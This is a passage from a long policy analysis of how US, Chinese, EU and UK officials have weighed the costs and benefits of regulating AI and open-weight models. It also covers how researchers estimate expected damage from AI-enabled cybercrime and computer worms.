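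The order's economic threshold for a fuller study was still $200 million a year when the rule came out. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) entry in the Federal Register's database classifies the rulemaking as "Other Significant", a category for rules below that threshold. That label may describe the planned repeal, because the entry now carries the repeal's title. If it also applied to the original rule, it is surprising, because that rule required licences for advanced chips worldwide.

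### From non-enforcement to repeal

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from the office that audits the government for Congress, records Commerce's reasons. The department called the policies behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it wanted to keep the United States at the forefront of AI. These reasons were about innovation and dominance, and Commerce apparently didn't weigh them against the harm that diverted weights could do, which the previous administration had called extreme four months earlier.

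GAO concluded in May 2026 that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect despite the announcement, and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) had reported in February that the bureau had sent a final rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" to OIRA for review.

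The repeal came in a different rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this rule removed most of the diffusion rule, including the export category for model weights. The repeal did not directly affect open models, which the category had never covered. But under the 2025 rule, officials could have ended that exemption by deleting a note from an existing control, whereas a future administration would first have to recreate the control.

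The November rule mainly covers chips. Exporters now need a licence if they know advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the requirement as closing a loophole in existing restrictions and mentions neither model weights nor the cost of misuse.

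Even so, the rule could affect open models indirectly. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argued that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Computing power is an obvious candidate, since a Chinese laboratory with less of it would have weaker models to publish. The shortage would also slow the laboratory's work on closed models and harmless research, so an analyst would have to count those losses too.

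### Promotion and a voluntary review

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which encouraged open models. The plan left developers to decide whether to release a model openly and called for a supportive environment, including better access to computing power for start-ups and academics. It cited benefits for start-ups and for organisations with sensitive data, as well as the strategic value of American models becoming the standard abroad.

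The plan discussed misuse elsewhere but put no monetary value on it. It called for government testing of frontier models for cyber and weapons risks, and for stricter screening of customers who order synthetic DNA. Such screening can stop an attacker whether the advice came from an open model, a closed model or a textbook, and it doesn't limit legitimate users of open weights. It could therefore be more cost-effective than restricting open weights, but the plan didn't compare the two.

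In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the security risks of AI. It gives the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The review is voluntary, unlike the EU's duties for general-purpose models. White House officials described the details to AI companies on August 4. People familiar with the framework told the Wall Street Journal that it covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and hacking (Ramkumar, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, 2026). American open-weight models were exempt, although Xinhua reported that they might face review later if their abilities jumped.

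Nobody outside the process can check how officials weighed the risks. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework in September. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked for its publication. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The focus on hacking suggests that the government had at least one kind of harm in mind, but there is no public sign that it estimated that harm.

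Considering misuse alone, the exemption looks backwards, because a test before release is worth more for an open model, which its developer can't fix or withdraw afterwards. The delay need not be expensive either. If an open model would bring $500 million of benefits a year, a 30-day wait would lose at most about $41 million. Testing would then break even if, in about one of every 240 releases, it found a problem that would otherwise have caused a $10 billion loss, and the developer fixed the problem or held the model back.

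There are reasonable arguments for the exemption. Tests of closed models can still provide the early warning that NTIA wanted, as long as those models stay ahead. A review of American open models also does nothing about Chinese ones, and it could push users towards them. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested that the administration might want more American open models after recent alarm about Chinese ones. If so, the exemption is partly industrial policy, and the benefit officials had in mind was market share for American models, whose monetary value they could have roughly estimated.

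Despite its enthusiasm, the administration left open-weight AI off its August 2026 list of 15 critical technologies for national security, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026).

Washington has been warier of Chinese open models, but it hasn't banned them. In October 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found that the government had not put their developers on the Entity List, its main export blacklist, for alleged large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Zhou described a mixture of bans on government purchases, technical defences by American companies and support for American open models. The harm from distillation is mainly a commercial loss to the company whose model is copied, which is separate from any harm a criminal might do with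 the copy.

### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to their catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The proposal would ban the export of 14 of the 40, including core technologies of large models trained on China's key sensitive data and of AI agents that serve defence, critical information systems or core government work.

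China's draft AI export controls would apply when a company deploys overseas a model containing restricted technology, but not when foreign customers use the model through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The 2025 US rule made the same distinction. The Chinese draft would also exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and give open-source exports a simpler licensing process.

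The American exemption covered publication itself, so a developer could release any model without asking permission. The Chinese one covers only what is already public, where a control would be useless. A developer that puts restricted technology into a new open model may need a licence before first releasing it, when a control can still work. Much depends on the final wording and on how simple the simpler process turns out to be. *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that some transfers have required advance registration since the day the draft came out.

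The commerce ministry named preventing misuse as one aim and said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. But officials emphasize national security and keeping core technologies in the country. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) described the revision as routine management not directed at any specific country. A government worried about losing its technological lead will restrict its most valuable models, which may not be the ones most useful to a fraudster or terrorist.

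The draft could still affect how American officials assess a restriction on open weights. One of the strongest objections to such a restriction is that developers elsewhere would keep publishing similar models. If the Chinese government began to hold back its developers' best models, criminals would have fewer substitutes, and an American restriction would prevent more harm. If the simpler licensing lets nearly every model through, the objection will be as strong as before.

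## How did the EU and UK assessments count harm from AI?

The European Commission estimated what its AI Act would cost a business for each system it built, but put no value on the harm the law would prevent. British officials did much the same two years later. Neither analysis covered models with published weights. The EU later added duties for general-purpose models, apparently without a separate impact assessment. Those duties do apply to open-weight developers.

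### How the Commission built up the costs

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) accompanied the April 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which covered applications rather than models. The proposal would ban a few practices, such as social scoring, and set requirements for "high-risk" systems such as recruitment software. It mostly addressed harms from the failures of lawful products, such as an unsafe machine or a hiring tool that discriminates against women, and only occasionally harms caused by criminals.

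The cost figures came from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies. The researchers estimated how much time staff would spend on each new requirement and multiplied it by a standard wage. The Commission used their estimates for an average AI system, which it assumed would cost €170,000 to develop.

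| Requirement | Maximum cost per system | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of data | €2,763 | Supplier |
| Documentation and traceability | €4,390 | Supplier |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Supplier |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Suppliers that don't already follow good practice |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | User, every year |

The first three rows add up to €10,780, which the Commission rounded to about €10,000. Companies would do some of this work anyway, so the Commission cut the figure by roughly a third, to between €6,000 and €7,000. It described this as 4% to 5% of the €170,000, but the correct range is 3.5% to 4.1%.

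The Commission then applied the 4% to 5% to a forecast of €65 billion in EU spending on AI in 2025. A law covering every system would cost about €3 billion that year. Since only 5% to 15% of systems were likely to be high-risk, the Commission estimated that the actual proposal would cost €100 million to €500 million. Checks by outside bodies would add about €100 million.

Because the Commission published each step, readers can see where the total might be wrong. Even the low end uses the highest spending forecast. The lowest forecast, €30 billion, would reduce it to about €60 million. The total also leaves out human oversight, which the Commission expected to cost users €5,000 to €8,000 a year for each system that needed it. At €170,000 each, €65 billion pays for about 380,000 systems. If 5% to 15% of them were high-risk and each had one user who had to supervise it, oversight would cost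 between about €100 million and €460 million a year, nearly doubling the published total.

The baseline, by contrast, may have inflated the Act's estimated cost. The Commission measured costs against a world without national AI laws, but argued elsewhere in the document that member states would probably pass such laws if the EU did nothing. In that case businesses would have faced similar or higher costs anyway, and the Act's extra cost could have been close to zero.

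### The benefits table

The draft assessment also had a table of benefits, which is preserved as an annex to the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021). The table lists its first benefit, "Fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights", as "Not quantifiable". According to the table's notes, this benefit is impossible to calculate, and their example is the value of avoiding violations of fundamental rights. More beneficial applications of AI are also listed as "Not quantifiable". Trust, legal certainty and wider use of AI are "Not directly quantifiable", meaning that someone could in theory calculate them with much more data or many assumptions.

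That is a defensible view of fundamental rights, since few people would want an official price for a fair trial. But the row also includes safety, and regulators have put prices on deaths, injuries and damaged property for decades. The Commission wrote that every option aimed to reduce these harms. Estimating the effect on safety would have required many assumptions, but the table's definitions class such effects as "not directly quantifiable" rather than impossible to calculate. Because safety shared a row with fundamental rights, it got the same treatment, even though an analyst could have tried to price it.

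In their study for the Commission, Renda and colleagues gave the risks of AI about 50 pages, roughly as many as compliance costs, and found that bias and discrimination were perhaps the best documented. Their evidence consists of court cases, investigations and academic studies of what can go wrong. An analyst would also need to know how often these harms occur and what share of them the law would prevent. The Commission had neither estimate. It expected its requirements to make violations "much less likely" but gave no percentage.

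The Commission did cite a figure for economic benefits, in a footnote. A 2020 estimate by the European Parliamentary Research Service was that a common EU framework for AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to GDP and 4.6 million jobs by 2030. That gain comes from having one set of rules instead of 27, and the estimate doesn't measure how much harm the rules would prevent.

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), which ministers with little time would have read, estimates compliance costs at €100 million to €500 million. On citizens, it says only that the law "will mitigate risks to their safety and fundamental rights".

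### Choosing an option without a net figure

The Commission had no value for the main benefit, so it could not subtract costs from benefits. Instead, it scored five options against the baseline, a simple form of the multi-criteria analysis that its guidance allows. A zero meant no improvement, and one, two or three plus signs meant partially better, better or much better. The table below gives the scores that match the Commission's written verdicts on its four objectives, along with its judgement on cost-effectiveness.

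| Option | Safety and rights | Legal certainty | Enforcement | Single market | Cost-effective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary label | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | Yes |
| Separate rules for particular uses | + | + | + | + | Yes |
| Rules for high-risk systems | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ | Yes |
| Rules for high-risk systems, voluntary codes for the rest | ++ | ++ | ++ | +++ | Yes |
| Rules for all AI systems | +++ | ++ | +++ | ++ | No |

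The Commission preferred the fourth option, although it received nine plus signs and rules for all AI systems received ten. The Commission told readers to compare scores only within a column. Plus signs for safety and for the single market have no common unit, so they can't be meaningfully added together.

The European Commission therefore relied on the last column to reject rules for all AI. It judged them disproportionate and not cost-effective because the extra cost would be high and the extra benefit small or zero. That judgement compares money with safety, a comparison the Commission had ruled out in the benefits table.

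The Commission could have made the same argument more openly with a break-even calculation. Rules for all AI would have cost €4 billion to €6 billion in 2025 including checks, at least €3.4 billion more than the preferred option. They would have been worth the extra cost only if they prevented more than €3.4 billion of harm a year from systems that the Commission considered low-risk. That seems unlikely, so the Commission was probably right.

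The same method gives a favourable result for the option the Commission chose. Compliance and checks would cost €200 million to €600 million in 2025, or at most €1.33 for each of about 450 million residents. Counting only these costs, the law would have been worthwhile if the average resident valued the added protection at €1.33 a year. Many would, although the figure leaves out the cost of human oversight and the loss of any useful products that companies decided not to build. The Commission could have published this calculation without assigning a monetary value to anyone's rights.

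### What the Regulatory Scrutiny Board asked for

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments before a proposal goes ahead. It discussed the draft in December 2020 and gave it a negative opinion, so the responsible department had to revise and resubmit it. The Board wanted to know how the Act would fit with planned rules on liability, what each policy option contained, and how large the costs were for the systems it would cover. It was particularly worried that fixed costs could keep small companies out of the market.

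On harm, the Board asked for a firmer justification for the four banned practices, an explanation of how officials could reliably identify high risks, and indicators that would show whether the law had worked. It did not ask for an estimate of how much harm the law would prevent, in money or in any other unit.

The European Commission's reviewers gave a positive second opinion in March 2021. Their one complaint was that the draft did not justify its cost figures or give their sources. They asked for a detailed account of where and why the costs differed from those in the supporting study. They attached the table with "Not quantifiable" in its top row and did not comment on that entry.

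Together, the two opinions show that the Board can delay a proposal over a weak cost estimate but won't delay one for lacking a harm estimate. It could hardly have demanded a number that nobody knew how to produce, but it could have asked for a break-even figure, or for safety and rights to go in separate rows.

The final assessment includes a plan to gather evidence. Suppliers would have to report serious incidents and breaches of fundamental rights, and authorities would count them by field, as a share of systems in use and as a share of citizens affected. These counts would give later analysts a baseline for some harms. However, they suit products whose suppliers know their customers, and developers of open-weight models usually don't know theirs.

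### The €31 billion dispute

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank belonging to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), published a far higher estimate of the Act's cost to the European economy, about €31 billion by 2025. In September the study team at CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) and accused the Center of misleadingly recombining the study's numbers.

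The figure is 17% of forecast EU investment in AI. The five requirements in the cost table add up to €29,277, or 17% of €170,000, and the Center wrote that the Act would add 17% to all spending on AI. The higher of the Commission's two sets of forecasts puts EU investment in AI at €182 billion over the years 2021 to 2025, and 17% of that is €30.9 billion. The table shows how that number changes as each of the Commission's assumptions replaces one of the Center's.

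| Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|
| All five requirements, every AI system, 2021 to 2025 | €30.9 billion |
| The same, for 2025 alone | €11.3 billion |
| Three requirements, minus work that companies do anyway | About €3 billion |
| The same, for high-risk systems only | €100 million to €500 million |

The last step makes the largest difference, and CEPS was clearly right about it, because the main requirements did not apply to all AI. The Center acknowledged this elsewhere in its report, but then counted whole sectors such as education and health as high-risk, while the proposal listed only particular uses within them, such as software that assesses students.

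The third row is more debatable. CEPS thought it safe to assume that companies already met some of the requirements, such as ensuring that their systems were accurate. That is reasonable for a well-run company, but the size of the discount for existing compliance is a guess. CEPS admitted that researchers could challenge its assumptions, including the 10% share of high-risk systems in its estimate.

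The two sides also disagreed about the cost to small companies. The Center warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product that required a quality management system, which is a set of documented procedures for controlling how a company designs and tests its products. CEPS had estimated that such a system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. CEPS pointed out that a company would pay the full amount only if it had no such system already, and could reuse the system for later products. Even so, the setup cost alone would exceed the average small or medium-sized company's annual value added, which the Commission put at €174,000. For a company without an existing system, the Center's warning was more accurate than the €6,000 to €7,000 in the official assessment.

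The highest and lowest estimates of compliance costs in this dispute differ by a factor of about 300, even though they come from the same study and compliance is supposed to be the easy part to calculate. Neither side mentioned the value of the harm the Act might prevent. The effects that the Center listed but could not quantify were all further costs. According to ITIF's summary, they included lower investment in European start-ups, slower digitisation and entrepreneurs moving abroad.

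### Open models and the later changes to the Act

The 2021 assessment is of little use for analyzing open weights. The Commission planned to certify each high-risk system for a specific intended purpose, and a general-purpose model doesn't have one. Anyone who substantially changed a system's purpose would take on the supplier's obligations. That rule works for a software company that adapts a model for hospitals, but a criminal who adapts one for fraud is unlikely to comply.

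The Council and the European Parliament added duties for general-purpose models while negotiating the Act in 2022 and 2023, and these duties have applied since August 2025. Developers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The Act exempts open-source models from the first two duties if the developer publishes the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share them. An open-weight model may therefore not qualify if its licence restricts who can use it.

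The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. The January 2025 US export rule, by contrast, exempted all published weights. The recitals to the AI Act, which explain its purpose, mention help with weapons and cyberattacks among the risks. The Act's duties for these models are the closest the EU has come to restricting open-weight models because of misuse.

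Neither the Council nor the Parliament seems to have published an impact assessment of the duties or of the exemption. Under a 2016 agreement between the EU institutions, they assess their own substantial amendments when they consider it appropriate and necessary, so they had no firm obligation to assess these. The recitals cite research, innovation and economic growth as reasons to support open-source release, but give no figures. The 2021 figures can't be used instead, because they are for an application costing €170,000, and training a model above the threshold costs many times that.

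The part of the Act that deals most directly with misuse therefore has even less analysis behind it than the part about recruitment software. An assessment would have been hard to write in 2023, when the most capable models were changing every few months. But the negotiators based the exemption on the benefits of openness and the threshold on when they judged the risks to outweigh those benefits. Nobody outside the negotiations can see how they weighed the two.

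In November 2025, the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital rules. The resulting amendment postpones the duties for high-risk systems. The proposal came with a staff working document instead of a full impact assessment, and that document focused on what businesses and public bodies would save.

Delaying a law appears to have no downside when an analyst counts only compliance costs. Suppose a law costs companies €500 million a year and its benefits are "not quantifiable". The analysis would show that postponing the law for a year saves €500 million, but it wouldn't include the benefits lost. There may have been good reasons for the delay, such as technical standards that were not ready, but a list of savings can't show whether it was worthwhile.

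Liability cases might eventually have provided some of the missing monetary values, because courts must set a sum for the damage when a victim wins. In 2021 the Commission planned to follow the AI Act with rules making it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by AI. It proposed them in 2022 and withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### How the UK priced trust but not harm

British officials had access to the EU's work when they assessed their own options. The government commissioned a study from the consultancy Frontier Economics, which largely finished it in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The study, *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), compared a central AI regulator with changes to the rules of existing regulators.

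In its annexes, Frontier Economics criticised analyses that count only compliance costs, citing the EU's supporting study as an example. It wanted to include effects on small firms, prices, investment, consumer trust and the sale of products that regulators would ban. Nearly all of these sensible additions concern the market for AI. If a regulator bans a harmful product, the model includes the developer's lost revenue but not the harm the ban prevents.

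The Frontier Economics report concluded that it "appears impossible" to estimate the monetary value of the harm that regulation would prevent, and warned readers against drawing conclusions from the quantitative results alone. Unlike the Commission, it also collected existing estimates to show how large the harms might be. One study put the cost of online harassment and hate in Australia at about £2.1 billion in medical costs and lost income. Another put the global cost of fake news at $78 billion.

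Both are estimates of misuse harm, but to use either in a cost-benefit analysis, an analyst would also need to know what share of the damage AI causes and how much of that share a given rule would prevent.

Frontier supplied hypothetical values for those shares in one case. A 2018 study had put the cost of workplace discrimination in the UK at £127 billion. If AI were responsible for 1% of that cost, and regulation cut the chance of a discriminatory outcome by 10%, the benefit would be £127 million, which Frontier rounded to about £100 million. This calculation multiplies effectiveness by expected harm. The percentages are not evidence, but readers can replace them with their own, which they couldn't do if the benefit were simply listed as "not quantifiable".

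The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) reprints the example but excludes it from the totals. The table shows the results over ten years, in 2019 prices.

| Option | Priced costs | Priced benefits | Net value | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing regulators, voluntary principles | £203.4 million | £35.9 million | −£167.6 million | Low |
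| Existing regulators with a duty to consider the principles, plus central support | £387.0 million | £35.9 million | −£351.1 million | Medium |
| Central regulator with rules like the EU's | £7,566.7 million | £56.7 million | −£7,510.1 million | High |

Every option's priced costs exceed its priced benefits, and the gap is larger for options that prevent more harm. If only priced effects counted, the government should have done nothing. It preferred the second option, which means it thought the unpriced benefits, including clearer rules and less harm, were worth at least £351.1 million. It also thought that moving from the second option to the third would bring unpriced benefits worth less than £7.2 billion. The assessment doesn't narrow these bounds, so it shows little about how much the government would spend to prevent harm from AI.

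The third option's estimated cost is doubtful. The department assumed that bringing each high-risk system into line with EU-style rules would cost £37,000, a figure it based on the same study the Commission had used. But the Commission's estimate was €6,000 to €7,000, or about £5,300 to £6,200 at the department's exchange rate. A lower figure would have made the EU's approach look much less expensive.

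All the benefits given a monetary value come from consumer trust, and the method shows that the department would use weak evidence when it wanted a figure. Experts guessed that the preferred option would raise trust by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The department took 40% of that, multiplied it by 0.12 to estimate the effect on people's intention to buy, and applied the result to AI revenues of £11,232 million and a profit margin of 10%. This gave £2.7 million in extra profit for 2023. The 0.12 came from research on online shopping, and the department gave it the lowest of its three confidence ratings.

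The department also acknowledged that it lacked evidence for some of the costs. In its list of sources, it wrote "No evidence to support this estimate" for the share of AI businesses that would act on the new principles. It used 80% for the preferred option and tested how the results changed at 60% and 100%. This is a good way to handle a guess, and the department could have done the same for harm, with a low, central and high value for the share of discrimination that AI causes.

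Doing so might have changed the result. If Frontier's £100 million were an annual benefit, it would be worth about £830 million over ten years at the Treasury's 3.5% discount rate, and the preferred option would show a gain of roughly £480 million. If it were a single sum, the option would still lose about £250 million. The department could not say which it was, because the 2018 study was no longer available online and nobody had recorded what period its £127 billion covered.

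## Can the expected damage from misuse be estimated?

Researchers can now roughly estimate how much damage AI might add to cybercrime, although many of their inputs are guesses. For biological weapons, they have a formula but no numbers they trust enough to use in it. The British government's consultants had thought it impossible to put a monetary value on the harm that AI regulation would prevent, but since late 2025 a few research groups have tried to estimate at least part of it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still describes the research on explicit risk estimates as limited.

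Most of this work starts from the same multiplication:

**expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success**

To find AI's contribution, the analyst calculates expected harm with and without AI and takes the difference. Suppose criminals make 10,000 ransomware attempts a year without AI, 5% of them succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. Expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 6%, expected harm is $144 million, so AI adds $44 million. Either change alone would have added only $20 million.

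That $44 million is the harm from AI of any kind. An analyst deciding about open weights needs to know how much of that harm would be avoided if developers kept the weights private, and most published damage models don't estimate that.

### From a benchmark score to a dollar figure

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method in most detail. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, and they divide the work into six steps:

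1. Choose a set of scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each stage succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world without AI, using incident reports and past cases.
4. Choose benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to indicate how much help a model could give.
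5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could do tasks of a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers into a range for total yearly losses.

In the second step, the analyst usually multiplies the chances of success at each stage of an attack. An attacker who has to break into a network, run a malicious program and then spread to other machines, with a 50% chance at each stage, succeeds one time in eight. If there are two independent ways to break in, the analyst calculates the chance that at least one works, which is 44% if one has a 30% chance and the other a 20% chance.

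The fifth step is the weakest, because nobody has data that connect a benchmark score to a number of crimes. The researchers name a test task and ask experts what would happen if it were the hardest task the attackers' model could reliably do. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts then discuss their reasons and answer again. A computer combines the answers using Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing a value for each quantity from one expert's ranges and multiplying the values together.

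Murray and colleagues also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice mistakes in the no-AI estimates. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity specialist, who objected to all three. This is mildly reassuring, but the test involved one person and provides no evidence about the estimates of AI's effect, which have no correct answer to check against.

### Nine scenarios and five imaginary experts

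The same group applied the method to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They built nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The others include data theft, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of infrastructure.

Researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine estimated only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, which alone could require 50 sets of estimates from each person. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented specialists with different backgrounds. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

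Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario, so their answers can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and these gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied, so the two groups' estimates of the total increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human answers had problems too. One expert gave a figure for a world with AI that was a third of the no-AI figure, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer however capable the model was.

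With the best AI of October 2025, estimated losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing. They were higher still for a hypothetical model that could do every task in the benchmarks. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from more attackers, and in others mainly from attacks being more likely to succeed or more damaging.

Estimated losses fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The rest of the fall seems to have come from the experts often giving narrower ranges than the no-AI estimates they started from, which cut off the highest values and lowered the average. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of costing $100 million and otherwise costs $1 million, for an average of $10.9 million. An expert who believes that AI doubles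 the usual cost to $2 million, but forgets the $100 million cases, will appear to believe that AI reduces losses by about four-fifths.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and given these problems they are right. They argue that publishing numbers still helps, because critics can point to the particular estimate they reject. It also makes it possible to disprove the models. If a model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and the damage doesn't, somebody has to find out which input was wrong.

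A more basic limitation for open-weight policy is that the risk models assume every attacker has full use of the AI's dangerous abilities, either by modifying an open model or by getting around a closed model's safeguards. The researchers defend this on the grounds that people can still jailbreak even the best closed models. But the assumption makes open and closed models equally dangerous, so the results can't show what restricting weights would achieve. The researchers suggest that later versions could multiply the harm by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access, which would be the most important number in the model for a decision about weights.

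### The losses that an average leaves out

Rare, very large losses are a problem even for a careful version of this method. The experts' ranges express their uncertainty about an average, such as the average damage per attack, not how much damage varies between attacks. When losses are fat-tailed, as damage from cyberattacks probably is, experts who think of a typical attack will set the average too low. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably underestimates total risk for this reason, and recommend modelling extreme losses separately. They add that officials might find the probability of losses above a certain amount more useful than an average.

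Records of past extreme losses may also be out of date. In 2024 the International Monetary Fund found that extreme cyber losses were four times as large as in 2017, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an analysis of export controls and cybersecurity. Some attacks have no useful record. To count as catastrophic, an attack on the US power grid would have to black out around 100 million people for about a week. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page estimates that this would be roughly 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far.

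In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) modelled one kind of extreme loss on its own. Worms are malicious programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves, and the ones they studied destroy or lock up data. They estimate that two such worms in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively, and that a worst-case version of either could have cost around $100 billion. WannaCry's code contained an accidental off switch that stopped the attack after seven hours.

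The two worms are also a rare real-world example of what can happen when a dangerous capability becomes public. Both used software exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed in secret. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploits in April 2017, and within two months other people had used them in both worms. Halstead and Righetti take this as evidence that developing such an exploit is harder than the rest of the work.

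Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters to imagine an AI model that would let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an exploit of this quality in three months. Unless told otherwise, respondents were to assume that the developer had published the weights without safeguards. With such a model, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The median estimate of total damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. Halstead and Righetti's own damage model, which covers only the first major worm, gave an increase of $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

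The survey also compared ways of releasing the model, which few other studies have done. The median respondent thought the risk would be lower if the model stayed closed behind safeguards, or if vetted defenders got a four-month head start before the weights were published. Respondents disagreed widely about how much each option would reduce the risk. Several pointed out that safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers, and some doubted that four months would give defenders enough time.

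Each wave of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, so Halstead and Righetti present the figures as orders of magnitude. The median expert expected AI to reach the scenario's level of capability in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029, but both answered before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model much better at writing exploits than its predecessors. Halstead and Righetti now call those dates conservative. They think it is hard to rule out that an open model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would already meet their definition.

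### How much cybercrime is there already?

To estimate the damage if AI increases cybercrime by 10%, an analyst needs to know how much damage cybercrime already causes. Published estimates of the worldwide total range from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions. One of the best known comes from the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures, which predicted damages of $10.5 trillion a year by 2025. Cybercrime Magazine's *The Cascading Economic Ripple Effects Of Cybercrime* (2026) still promoted that figure in February 2026. Companies that sell security products have an interest in high estimates.

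*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviews 27 estimates and then makes its own, using surveys of victims where possible. It scales up an American survey of individuals to get about $200 billion a year in stolen money, and a British government survey of businesses to get another $200 billion in thefts, ransoms and clean-up costs. It then adds about $100 billion for spending on defence against cybercrime. The total is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

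This is the most useful baseline so far, but it has limitations. The surveys cover two rich countries, and patterns of crime may be different elsewhere. The total leaves out stolen trade secrets, damaged reputations and business lost while systems are down, so the true cost is probably higher. The total also counts defence spending as damage. If companies responded to AI by buying better protection, and losses from crime fell by less than they spent, measured damage would rise even though there were fewer victims.

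Under Circular A-4, an American agency should focus on people in the United States, so it would also have to estimate their share of the damage. If it took a quarter of the total, roughly the American share of the world economy, it would start from $125 billion.

By contrast, victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's complaint centre in 2024. An agency that used this incomplete record would have a baseline about one-thirtieth of the global estimate, and its figure for AI's contribution would be proportionally smaller.

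A 20% increase in cybercrime would add $100 billion a year in damage, and Lukosiute and colleagues think that making existing kinds of attack more efficient could be enough to cause it. They also conclude that the data are too poor for anyone to detect AI-driven increases directly. Open models could therefore add tens of billions of dollars in damage without any visible change in the totals, which is a problem for a policy of waiting for evidence. Officials would have to look for other signs, such as AI-written code in malicious software or criminals discussing AI tools on their forums.

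### A factor of two for open weights

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the $500 billion baseline to estimate how much expected harm one model might add, and gives a separate number for open weights. It uses expected harm as a common unit for comparing the safety thresholds that AI companies have set for themselves.

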